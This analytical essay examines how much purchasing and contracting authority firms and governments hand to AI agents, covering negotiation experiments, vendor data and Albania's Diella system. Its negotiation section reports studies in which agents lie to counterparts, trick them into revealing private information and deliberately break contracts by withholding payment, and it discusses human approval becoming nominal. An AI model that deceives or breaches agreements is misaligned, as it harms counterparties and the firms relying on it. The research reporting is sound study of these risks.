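If people keep the real decisions, agents in 2030 will draft most tenders, permit applications and filings, and compare most bids. They will act alone mainly on tail spend, the many small purchases that a company's buyers have no time to negotiate one by one, and on software changes that are easy to undo. Their spending limits will rise slowly and sometimes fall after a loss. Buyers will spend more of their week writing instructions for agents and investigating exceptions. Reviews that used to take four years will mostly still take more than three. People will change or reject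 a noticeable share of what agents propose. If large companies instead let agents sign major contracts alone for several years and lose no more money than their rivals, that will be strong evidence against this view.

If people stay in name only, the rules on signatures will look much the same in 2030 as today. They may require more signatures, since adding a signatory is an easy response to an accident. But each signatory will approve many times more documents than in 2025 and spend far less time on each. Some firms may hire people mainly for their licences. After a serious failure, investigators will find that the person responsible approved hundreds of other items the same day. If regulators enforced limits on how many approvals one person may give, that would count against this prediction.

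To find out whether its staff still oversee an agent in substance or only in name, a firm could plant serious mistakes among the agent's proposals and count how many the staff catch. A low refusal rate would not settle the question, because a good agent makes few proposals that people should refuse.

### The points that divide the three views

1. Can agents be trusted to commit alone? The competition view needs agents that save more than their mistakes cost, even on large contracts. People are more likely to keep real decisions if agents remain unreliable outside routine cases. The in-name-only view needs only agents good enough that their approvers stop reading. Average accuracy is a poor guide here, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards science AI agent reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately. An agent that gets 98 orders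 in 100 right may be excellent or ruinous, depending on whether the other two are slightly overpriced or buy the wrong battery.

2. Has authority moved, or only drafting? A survey in which 90 percent of purchasing departments use AI would fit all three views. It is more useful to know how much an agent may spend before a person has to approve, and whether that limit is rising.

3. Is competition the cause? Firms might also hand over work because they cannot find staff, or because their software supplier has added an agent to a product they already use. They could reverse such decisions more easily than decisions their rivals had forced on them. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned towards collaboration between people and AI after full automation disappointed them. They give no count. If those businesses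 prosper, the competition view loses much of its force.

4. Will the rules hold? The competition view expects governments to drop requirements for a human signatory where they get in the way. Both of the other views expect most of those requirements to survive, though firms may also keep people for their own reasons. A reform that gives an officer 30 days instead of 90 to decide is different from one that lets an agent decide, even if both make permits faster.

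5. Does the required person check? This is the main difference between staying in substance and staying in name, and a count of jobs or signatures would not reveal it. It matters a great deal to the safety proposals that leave the acting to people. An engineer who seals every drawing unread gives about as much protection against a dangerous design as no engineer at all.

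## How well AI agents negotiate when nobody checks them

The competition view holds only if agents that commit to deals without human approval save more than their mistakes cost. Researchers have run enough experiments to roughly quantify those mistakes, at least for small, simple deals.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which one AI agent bought goods from another. They left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that come with commercial negotiation products, to see how the models bargain without them.

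### A contract with a known right answer

In the experiment, a retailer's agent buys from a manufacturer's agent. Each unit costs the manufacturer $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and have to agree on a quantity q and a single total payment T. The buyer knows whether demand is strong (about 80 units) or weak (about 40). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Their expected profits are

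buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q

where D is demand, which varies around its average, and E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the retailer can expect to sell. When demand is strong, the best order is 80 units, of which the retailer can expect to sell about 76. That leaves about $2,160 of profit for the two firms to share, and the payment decides who gets how much.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, game theory's account of how two fully rational sides would bargain. Each side makes the best offer for itself given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs after every offer. If the buyer opens, the size of its order reveals its demand and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, a buyer with strong demand accepts at once, while one with weak demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round.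 Bargaining would therefore take 1 round when the buyer opens and an average of 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall.

The nine models included three flagships, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The middle tier was GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, and the weakest tier was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B. In the main part of the experiment, each model bargained with copies of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the available profit, before deducting any cost of delay. Most of the shortfall in profit came from slightly wrong terms in otherwise sensible contracts.

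They were slow, though, taking 2.98 rounds on average. Sellers that made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between strong and weak demand, which was the wrong quantity for either kind of buyer.

To measure the effect of delay, Liang and Xu reduced each side's profit with every extra round. If each extra round cuts profit by 10 percent, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9², or 81 percent, of the same deal in the first. In their harshest settings, one side loses 60 percent per round and would keep 16 percent by the third. Averaged over all the settings, the agents' share of the available profit falls from 95.4 to 66.2 percent, while the benchmark achieves 96.4 percent. The delay lowers the agents' share by 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the setting.

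These losses would be much smaller in practice, because a round between two agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test. Delay matters more when a person has to approve every offer. If each approval takes half a day, two extra rounds add a day. An unsupervised agent therefore loses almost nothing by haggling, which adds a little to the pressure to remove the approver. A firm can avoid most of the delay by having a person approve only the final contract.

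### Ten thousand small contracts

The agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose their own side money. The weakest models still made such a contract in 19.2 percent of their deals, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the flagships. In about four fifths of these cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, an agent could multiply 80 units by $60 to get $4,800 and accept a price of $4,700, when the retailer can expect only about $4,560 in sales.

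Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. The failure rate was 36.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason, had a failure rate of 2.9 percent.

Suppose a company lets agents sign 10,000 small contracts a year. If each ten-minute check costs $10, as before, checking them all costs $100,000 a year. The figures in the table are for a buyer who catches every bad contract.

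| Agents | Deals that lose one side money | Bad contracts in 10,000 | Cost of checking per bad contract found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tier | 19.2% | 1,920 | $52 |
| Middle tier | 0.6% | 60 | about $1,700 |
| Flagships from different makers | 0.2% | about 21 | about $4,800 |

The last row comes from a further 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies. Three of these negotiations ended in a loss-making contract. None did when flagships negotiated with copies of themselves, but that result covers only 720 negotiations, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, or 40 contracts in 10,000. Suppliers would bear some of the losses, although a supplier that loses money on a contract may fail to deliver.

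With the weakest models, a human check is well worth its cost. The flagship models' rate is close to the one mistake in 500 orders in the earlier example, where checking air filter orders was not worth the cost, so the competition view looks right about purchases of that kind. But a 0.2 percent chance of losing $500,000 on a large contract is an expected loss of $1,000, which would pay for more than 16 hours of a buyer's time.

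Software could do some of the checking. Liang and Xu recommend a program that recalculates both sides' profit before a deal becomes binding, and consider it essential for the weakest models. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it. Outcomes varied less with the program for both models they tried, but they ran only 30 trials per condition. A separate task in which three parties had to divide resources almost always failed. A profit check also requires someone to state the value of the purchase in numbers beforehand.

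### Who gains depends on who made the model

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, it was 91 percent.

The reason became clearer when flagship models from different makers negotiated with each other. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the profit on average as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro kept 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Gemini often opened by claiming more than four fifths of the profit, whereas Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly added a modest margin to its costs. On the $2,160 deal, the average shares imply that a manufacturer facing a Gemini buyer would keep about $450 with Qwen3-Max as its seller and about $990 with GPT-5.2.

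The three companies ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, so the ranking does not depend on persuasive language. The experiment cannot show which part of each company's training produces it. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better. GPT-5.2 gave up 35 percent of the profit when it sold to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini gave up 52 percent when it sold to GPT-5.2. The instructions mattered more than which company made the model or how strong it was. An agent that its owner had described as patient held out for more.

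A profit check would miss all of this, since both sides make money on every contract. A company could give away a large part of its margin over thousands of deals without signing one that looked wrong. A person who approved the contracts one at a time might miss it too.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how easily people overlook such a disadvantage. In December 2025, the company gave each of 69 employees $100 and an agent to trade their belongings with colleagues. The agents interviewed their users for less than ten minutes, then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees did exchange the goods.

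In parallel runs of the market, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They weren't told which one they had. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

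Professional buyers with price records would probably notice more than volunteers clearing out their cupboards. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A person would have stopped that purchase in seconds, while measuring price or profit would not reveal the mistake.

### Contracts whose value is uncertain

Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas. A firm that signs a year-long supply contract has no such formula, because the contract's value depends on prices and deliveries that are still unknown. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) on this harder case.

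Two AI agents, one running a catering supplier and the other acting as its customer, negotiated contracts in ordinary language covering 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. The negotiations took place in six environments. In the hardest ones, ingredient prices moved unpredictably, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The agents reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 24 of those deals (15.1 percent) left one agent worse off than no deal would have.

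When conditions were predictable, the contracts were good. In the two most unpredictable environments, contracts benefited both sides on average for only three of the nine model pairings in one and seven in the other. A simple program that starts with high demands and gradually concedes did better than the language models. No agent specified what should happen if a delivery fell short unless the researchers prompted it to.

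These models are newer than the flagships in Liang and Xu's experiment, yet they made far more bad deals, so the difficulty of the task must explain most of the difference. The result doesn't imply 1,500 bad contracts in 10,000, because Sajja and Zimmermann chose how many of the environments would be hard. Still, a small deal is evidently not always safe to delegate. An order for air filters resembles Liang and Xu's experiment, but the battery contract, with its warranty and the battery's gradual loss of capacity, is much closer to Sajja and Zimmermann's.

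Sajja and Zimmermann also tested whether agents keep to a contract once it is in force. They gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that kept to the contract as long as they did. The agents' only instruction was to maximise their own gain, and there were no courts and no repeat business. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, broke the contract in 90 percent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after the goods had arrived. Claude Opus 5, as the supplier, broke it in 42 percent. When the researchers prohibited the agents from breaking the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned less.

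A company would presumably give its agent such an instruction, and its lawyers would insist on it. But a manager who only approves the signing would not see a breach ten weeks later. To control what an agent commits the firm to, a person or a system has to check the payments too.

### How people do at the same task

A firm choosing between an agent and a human buyer needs to know how often human buyers make mistakes. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with students who had just taken a negotiation course at an American business school. In an exercise about a job offer, pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 96 percent for pairs of GPT-5 agents and 80 percent for pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents. Extra software that helped the agents track the other side's preferences and plan each round raised Claude's figure to 90 percent.

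Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5, over the price of a property and over another job offer. GPT-5 did at least as well as the students, although those in the job offer exercise had just had lessons in the skills they needed for it.

This is good evidence that a strong agent can haggle as well as an educated beginner. An experienced buyer also knows the suppliers, and none of these exercises tested that. Zhu and colleagues screened out models that could not reliably walk away when no worthwhile deal existed, so their 13 models are better than a random selection. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 percent and GPT-5.2 had one of about 34 percent, while xAI's models had much lower rates. A company might have to answer to a supplier for its agent's lies.

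*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, an international competition in which participants wrote the instructions and agents did the bargaining. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants. Friendly agents that asked questions reached more deals and got more out of them. Dominant agents claimed a larger share when they reached a deal, but long conversations were more likely to end without one. One agent told to be ruthless did poorly because other agents kept walking away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Some agents did well by tricking their counterparts into revealing private information.

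In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The employees had mostly told their agents what tone to take, whereas some of the competition's best entrants had specified how to prepare and when to walk away. If that explains the difference, a purchasing department would keep some influence over its agents' results after it stopped approving their deals, as long as its staff still knew how to negotiate.

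### Buying for weeks at a time

Most of these experiments treat each negotiation as separate, but a purchasing agent also has to remember what it has ordered and what the firm needs. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

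Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. With better stock records and a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A person still had to approve every purchase, so the improvement is little evidence of how well an agent would buy alone.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent running on the same model. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This is a small example of how a reviewing agent can miss the same problems as the agent it reviews.

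Andon Labs has since removed the human approver. In its newer businesses, a lead agent directs other agents that handle procurement, logistics and customers, and people do only the physical work, according to Fortune (2026). In San Francisco, an agent was given $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a shop and soon placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. One of its mistakes was ordering too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In September the shop was still losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

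Andon Labs' Stockholm café, run by an agent built on Google's Gemini, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it then bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model can consider at once. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café usually made fewer than ten sales a day, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

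The unnecessary orders are better evidence of how well the agent managed the café than the losses are, because many cafés fail under human managers and nobody ran a second café with a person in charge for comparison. Each order was cheap enough that an ordinary limit on single orders would not have stopped it. A stock list probably would have, as the second phase of Project Vend suggests.

### The result that would settle it

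AI companies have already replaced most of these models. The flagships in Liang and Xu's experiment date from late 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Sajja and Zimmermann tested, is newer, but OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. Some failures have quickly become rarer from one generation to the next. GPT-4o-mini signed loss-making contracts in more than a third of its deals, while the tier that includes GPT-5-mini did so in 0.6 percent. Newer models will probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes and remember their orders for longer. There is less reason to expect them to stop breaking contracts of their own accord, because GPT-5.6 Sol earned more by withholding payment than it would have by complying.

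None of these experiments tested agents on large, real contracts. A company could do so by randomly assigning several thousand purchases, from air filters to equipment worth millions, to three groups. In the first group an agent would commit alone, in the second a buyer would approve the agent's final contract, and in the third a buyer would negotiate without an agent. The company would follow each contract until the warranty expired and then compare total costs, including staff time. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in n contracts, its rate of serious mistakes is probably below 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 contracts without a serious mistake. Few companies sign that many large contracts in a year, so several might have to pool their results.

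If the agents that committed without approval cost the least, even on large contracts and with their worst losses counted, firms would have little commercial reason to keep an approver. If buyers caught enough expensive mistakes to pay for their time, competition would favour keeping them. If the approved contracts turned out no better, and a later audit found serious mistakes in contracts the buyers had signed, the buyers would have been approving contracts without really checking them.

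## How much buying companies and governments have handed over

Firms already let AI agents buy things, and one government has announced that an AI system would award all its contracts. They have mostly handed over the work of preparing purchases. Agents can commit money in some cases, mainly for tail spend (low-value purchases) and for bids that follow a price formula, but nobody has published figures on how much money that involves.

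### How software negotiates a small contract

Suppose the factory buys 400 wooden pallets a year at $20 each and pays the supplier after 30 days. A 3 percent discount would save $240 a year, which pays for only four hours of a buyer who costs $60 an hour. Software can negotiate hundreds of these contracts at very little extra cost. A typical negotiation has four steps:

1. **A buyer sets the limits.** The software may pay up to $20 a pallet, pay between 15 and 60 days after delivery, and commit the factory for up to two years. The buyer also states what each concession is worth. At 8 percent interest, paying 30 days later is worth about 13 cents a pallet.
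2. **The software makes an offer.** It writes to the supplier and proposes $19 a pallet, with payment after 60 days.
3. **The two sides exchange counteroffers.** The supplier's sales manager asks for $20 and payment after 15 days. That is slightly worse for the factory than the present contract, so the software proposes $19.40, payment after 30 days and a two-year contract.
4. **They conclude a contract.** The sales manager accepts, and the software puts the agreed terms into the factory's standard contract. If the supplier had insisted on $20.50 or wanted to rewrite the liability clause, the software would have passed the case to the buyer.

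This is the third level of handover if the buyer has to approve the finished contract, and the fourth if the contract takes effect without approval. The earlier steps are the same, so a firm can move from one level to the other by changing a setting.

Walmart tried this kind of negotiation in 2021 with a chatbot from Pactum, an automated negotiation company. The suppliers sold goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart's buyers decided in advance which terms they wanted and what they could offer in return. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of 89 suppliers, compared with a target of 20 percent. Negotiations took 11 days on average and saved 1.5 percent. These figures come from *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 Harvard Business Review article co-written by a Walmart executive, so they are not independent.

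A saving of 1.5 percent on the pallets would be $120, the cost of two hours of the buyer's time. That small return explains why nobody had negotiated many of these contracts before. The trial also took place well before the current generation of AI models, which suggests that narrow limits did more than the AI's negotiating skill to persuade Walmart to delegate.

### When suppliers send agents too

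Newer systems run whole competitions between suppliers. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market* (Holland, 2026) gives figures for one of them, a platform run by the software company Keelvar. Holland is Keelvar's founder and chief executive, so the figures come from the vendor.

Keelvar counts sourcing events, in which a buyer invites suppliers to bid for an order. In the three months to July 2026, agents ran about 15,000 events a month and people ran about 1,700. The agents' share was 90 percent, up from about 71 percent in spring 2025.

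An agent running an event first collects requirements from the employee who needs the goods, and it does not proceed until they are complete. It then selects and invites suppliers, collects their bids, tells them how they rank, lets them improve their offers and recommends a winner. Holland advises customers to set a spending threshold above which a person must approve the award. Some customers evidently let the agent make the award below that threshold, since Holland describes events that finish without waiting for anyone.

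An event "operated" by an agent could therefore be at the second, third or fourth level. Holland doesn't give the thresholds or the share of awards that nobody approved.

The number of events that people run has roughly tripled since 2023, so agents have not reduced it. Holland says most of the agents' events would not have taken place before, because employees took a single quote or kept paying an old rate. This counts somewhat against the idea that agents are pushing out professional buyers. But somebody used to place those orders, even if no buyer looked at them, and a warehouse manager who used to phone a familiar supplier has lost some discretion to the agent.

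The average event took 26 days in early 2023 and 1.9 days in mid-2026, partly because agents have added a huge number of small, quick events. The large negotiations that people run may have become only slightly faster. If the 90 percent of events that agents run took no time and the other 10 percent took 19 days each, the average would be 1.9 days.

In December 2025, some suppliers began using agents to bid. Keelvar recorded 74 of these machine-to-machine negotiations that month and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8 percent of all events. July's total was nearly three times June's, and the average over three months was 668. Holland says the monthly figures fluctuate as individual suppliers automate new categories, so a few suppliers may account for much of the growth. Keelvar counts an event as machine-to-machine even if only one supplier used an agent and the others replied by hand.

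The supplier's agent is usually much simpler than the AI models that negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiment. A haulage company, for example, enters its base rates, surcharges and volume discounts once. The agent calculates a price for each request and responds when the buyer's agent asks for a better one. Holland finds that these agents are spreading fastest where requests are frequent and urgent and prices follow a formula, as with freight, parcels, packaging and maintenance supplies.

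An agent that quotes at 2 a.m. on a public holiday can win an order that a sales manager would have missed. This resembles Critch's story, in which automated firms prefer to deal with each other, although here they have an advantage only in trades that need little judgement. Holland expects more than half of Keelvar's events to be machine-to-machine by the end of 2027. Their share would have to grow sixfold in 17 months, and growth will be harder once the trades with simple price formulas have been automated.

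The suppliers have handed over more authority than it may seem. If a bid is binding once the buyer accepts it, the haulage company's agent commits the company to a price that no employee has looked at, which is the fourth level of handover. The company's main protection is an accurate price formula. If someone forgets to update the fuel surcharge, the agent could win many loss-making jobs before anyone notices.

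### Amazon's budgets for agents

In November 2026, Amazon began letting companies authorise agents to buy on AWS Marketplace, its online store for business software, without waiting for a person. A company can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules about which purchases need approval (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*).

Suppose a product manager asks an agent to build a website with a login page. Many companies buy the sign-in service from an outside vendor. Previously, the agent might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase. Now it can choose a service, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month while it builds a working prototype. Matt Yanchyshyn, the vice president responsible for the Marketplace, argues that the product manager may not know which service to choose. Customers can still require approval for every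 purchase, or they can let agents buy a whole category of products "100% independently".

A month's subscription is fairly safe to delegate because the company can cancel it. But a sign-in service also handles users' personal data, which the company cannot simply take back. Many firms therefore require their IT staff to review a vendor's security before anyone uses its product. In a June 2026 survey by the software review site G2, 39 percent of business software buyers named these reviews as the biggest cause of delay after choosing a vendor. An agent with permission to spend $500 may still have to wait for a person who controls access to the data.

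AI is speeding up that review too. Amazon is working with Drata and Vanta, two companies that help software vendors collect evidence of their security practices. Drata's agent checks a vendor's documents against a buyer's requirements, which may number 50 or 60, and quotes the passage that supports each conclusion for a reviewer to check. According to Drata's chief executive, this reduces weeks of correspondence to minutes. The agent only makes recommendations, but Drata may now be helping the vendor prepare the evidence and the buyer assess it, so a mistake in how its software interprets a requirement could affect both.

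Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at Vanta, expects agents to make more small, frequent purchases entirely on their own. For deals worth seven, eight or nine figures, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop". This is one executive's expectation, and it may not hold indefinitely. It also doesn't clearly cover purchases between a few thousand dollars and $1 million. The competition view and the view that people keep the real decisions differ most about these purchases, and a firm might make hundreds of them a year.

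Amazon's change makes the fourth level easy to adopt, but it doesn't show how many customers have adopted it. Each company sets its own budgets. If the typical budget is $200 a month, companies have handed over very little authority. If it reaches $50,000 within two years, the competition view will look much stronger.

### Pilots, routine use and permission to act

For its 2026 study of technology procurement, the consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 chief information officers, procurement leaders and specialist buyers in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Most of their companies were testing agents or had deployed them. Surveys like this can give the impression that agents are already in charge of purchasing.

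The study examined six uses: finding vendors, writing requests for proposals, analysing contracts, analysing spending, monitoring risks and tracking suppliers' performance. An agent could do all six without the authority to place an order.

BCG asked separately how much autonomy the agents had. Its categories match the four levels of handover, except that BCG combines the first two. A clear majority of companies kept a person in control. Routine use of agents is therefore much more common than permission for them to act alone.

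Trust was the most common organisational barrier to further deployment, cited by 71 percent of respondents. Security and intellectual property risks came next at 66 percent, then regulatory uncertainty at 57 percent and accountability for agents' actions at 53 percent. These answers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt more slowly than the technology improves. So does an account from a firm that installs these systems for clients. One of its projects took 12 months because each component had to be tested and then connected to the rest.

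BCG also found that companies with full deployments reported greater internal benefits, such as time saved, than companies with pilots. BCG attributes this to full deployments connecting several processes. But companies are also more likely to expand a pilot that went well, so full deployments would look better even if expansion achieved nothing. BCG advises companies on such projects, which is another reason for caution.

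Respondents reported better negotiated terms less often than savings in time and effort. A firm that saves staff time by using an agent to analyse contracts has a reason to keep using it, but not necessarily a reason to let it sign them. But one carmaker that redesigned its whole purchasing process around AI eventually gained more than ten times as much from better commercial results as from internal savings. If other firms repeat that result without losing control of their spending, the pressure to delegate will increase.

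BCG surveyed technology buyers, who may be more comfortable with agents than people who buy steel or cleaning services. The survey is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much buyers as a whole have handed over to agents.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to go much further than any company. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. According to MercoPress's *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), the aim was to end human involvement in bidding. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

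Albania wanted to take officials out of contract awards so that they could not sell them. Corruption scandals had damaged trust in its public tenders, and the country hopes to join the European Union. This motive differs from the one in the competition view, which is to buy faster than a rival.

Diella started as a chatbot on the government's online services portal in January 2025. When the president approved the cabinet on 15 September, the decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister" and did not list Diella as a minister, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Three days later, the government played a speech in parliament in which Diella's avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). In October, DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions, and an IT specialist described it as just a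 chatbot.

The later plans were more modest than the announcement. Diella would help draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check that bidders' documents were complete and valid. A procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

In March 2026, Rama said a very high percentage of the procurement process would no longer involve people. In the same speech, which the Albanian Government published in English, he said "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission". Both statements can be true, because Diella could do nearly all the work on a tender while the commission kept all the formal authority to award it. Telegrafi also reported, in *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, that the final decision would stay with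 the commissions.

Albania did move some authority, but to other people. According to Rama's speech, the government had moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a specialised Central Purchasing Operator over the previous year. This reorganisation may have ended a minister's influence over a tender, whether or not Diella ever evaluates bids.

Brojka (2026) explains in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that 2024 amendments to Albanian law allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, monitor whether suppliers carry out their contracts, and help automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint. This last use comes closest to giving AI a power of its own, because a freeze can delay a contract. The amendments do not specify which institution would be liable if the system went wrong. Brojka also understood that the government would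 buy a separate AI system for procurement, so the system that eventually evaluates bids may not be the one that Rama presented.

In August 2026, prosecutors were investigating allegations that senior officials at the agency that developed Diella had rigged tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. The case still illustrates a weakness in the original idea, because even with officials removed from the award, people still build the system, choose its data and change its settings. Brojka adds that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly.

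### When Albania's system starts

The government's statements about when procurement will start using AI seem to contradict each other. In September 2026, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reported that Economy and Innovation Minister Delina Ibrahimaj aimed to include AI by the autumn of the following year, 2027. On 7 October, Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) quoted her as expecting the first procedures "within the autumn of this year".

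The difference may come from the phrase "next autumn" in the headline of the September statement. In September, that could mean either the season about to begin or the one a year later, and the agency's writer may have taken it to mean the later one. The October report is more recent and quotes Ibrahimaj directly, so it is better evidence of what the minister intended.

But the intention may have been optimistic. In a 17 November speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama presented a new model for centralised purchasing and said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The government is unlikely to build that system and run the country's tenders on it in the same season. Officials most likely hoped to use AI in some procedures in late 2026, with the full system following in 2027 or later.

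According to the November statement, technology will support every stage, but people will still make the decisions. Businesses will no longer have to collect certificates for each bid, because Diella will draw the information from more than 40 public registers. It will also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. The public broadcaster's website announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026). Six days earlier, 24 Orë's *Rama* had reported that Prime Minister Rama aimed to run procurement entirely through AI. As in March, he seems to be describing the work and not the final decision.

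Diella could greatly influence tenders without the authority to award them. If a town needs ten vans and the specification requires a payload that only one dealer's van can carry, that dealer has won before the committee opens a bid. A committee that receives Diella's specification, price limit and ranking would have to study all three to exercise its own judgement. Albania holds thousands of tenders a year, and Rama has said that many past mistakes came from a lack of expertise. Committees with too little time or knowledge could easily approve whatever Diella ranks first.

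### Washington, Beijing and Brasília

Other governments have made less dramatic promises, and they use AI mostly to prepare and check purchases. Brojka cites a 2025 study of AI in public procurement by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of the AI models the study covered, 54 percent supported planning and other work before the tender, 31 percent supported the tender itself, and only 4 percent helped with operational work.

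In US federal contracting, only a contracting officer with written authority can commit the government's money. The Army's DORA program, which is ordinary automation, only collects records about a bidder from federal databases. The officer then judges whether the company is fit to receive the contract. Brojka also mentions American cities and agencies that use chatbots to answer suppliers' questions. All these uses are at the first or second level, and the officer still makes the award.

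China has gone further in using AI to evaluate bids. Some local tendering centres have software that checks documents, compares bids and looks for signs that supposed rivals wrote their bids together, such as identical mistakes. Some systems also suggest scores. A committee of mostly outside experts still evaluates the bids and signs the report, so this is the second level. But if the experts nearly always adopt the suggested scores, the software will in practice decide many of the winners.

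Brojka's paper gives the example of Alice, a system that Brazil's federal comptroller's office developed to look for signs of fraud in public purchasing. It alerts auditors, who decide whether to act. Alice gives people more control over purchasing, because auditors could never read every tender themselves. A system like Alice could check a purchasing agent if the two came from different developers.

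### What share of the money

The table grades each case by the highest level of handover that the evidence supports. The last column gives the figure that would best show whether real control has moved.

| Case | Level of handover | Most useful missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's trial with Pactum | 3 or 4 | Share of contracts that a buyer reviewed before they took effect |
| Buyers' agents on Keelvar | 2 to 4, depending on the customer's threshold | Value of awards that nobody approved |
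| Suppliers' agents on Keelvar | 4, for prices that follow a formula | Losses from wrong bids |
| Agents on AWS Marketplace | Up to 4, if the customer allows it | Typical budget, and how fast it rises |
| Most companies in BCG's survey | 1 to 3 | Share of proposals that people change or reject |
| Albania | 4 as announced in 2025, 2 as planned in 2026 | How often committees depart from the system's ranking |
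| US federal contracting | 1 or 2 | Time officers spend on each award |
| Bid evaluation in China | 2 | How often experts change a suggested score |
| Fraud detection in Brazil | 2 | Share of alerts that auditors investigate |

For companies, the most informative measure would be the share of spending that agents commit without approval:

unsupervised share = value of contracts that no person approved / value of all contracts

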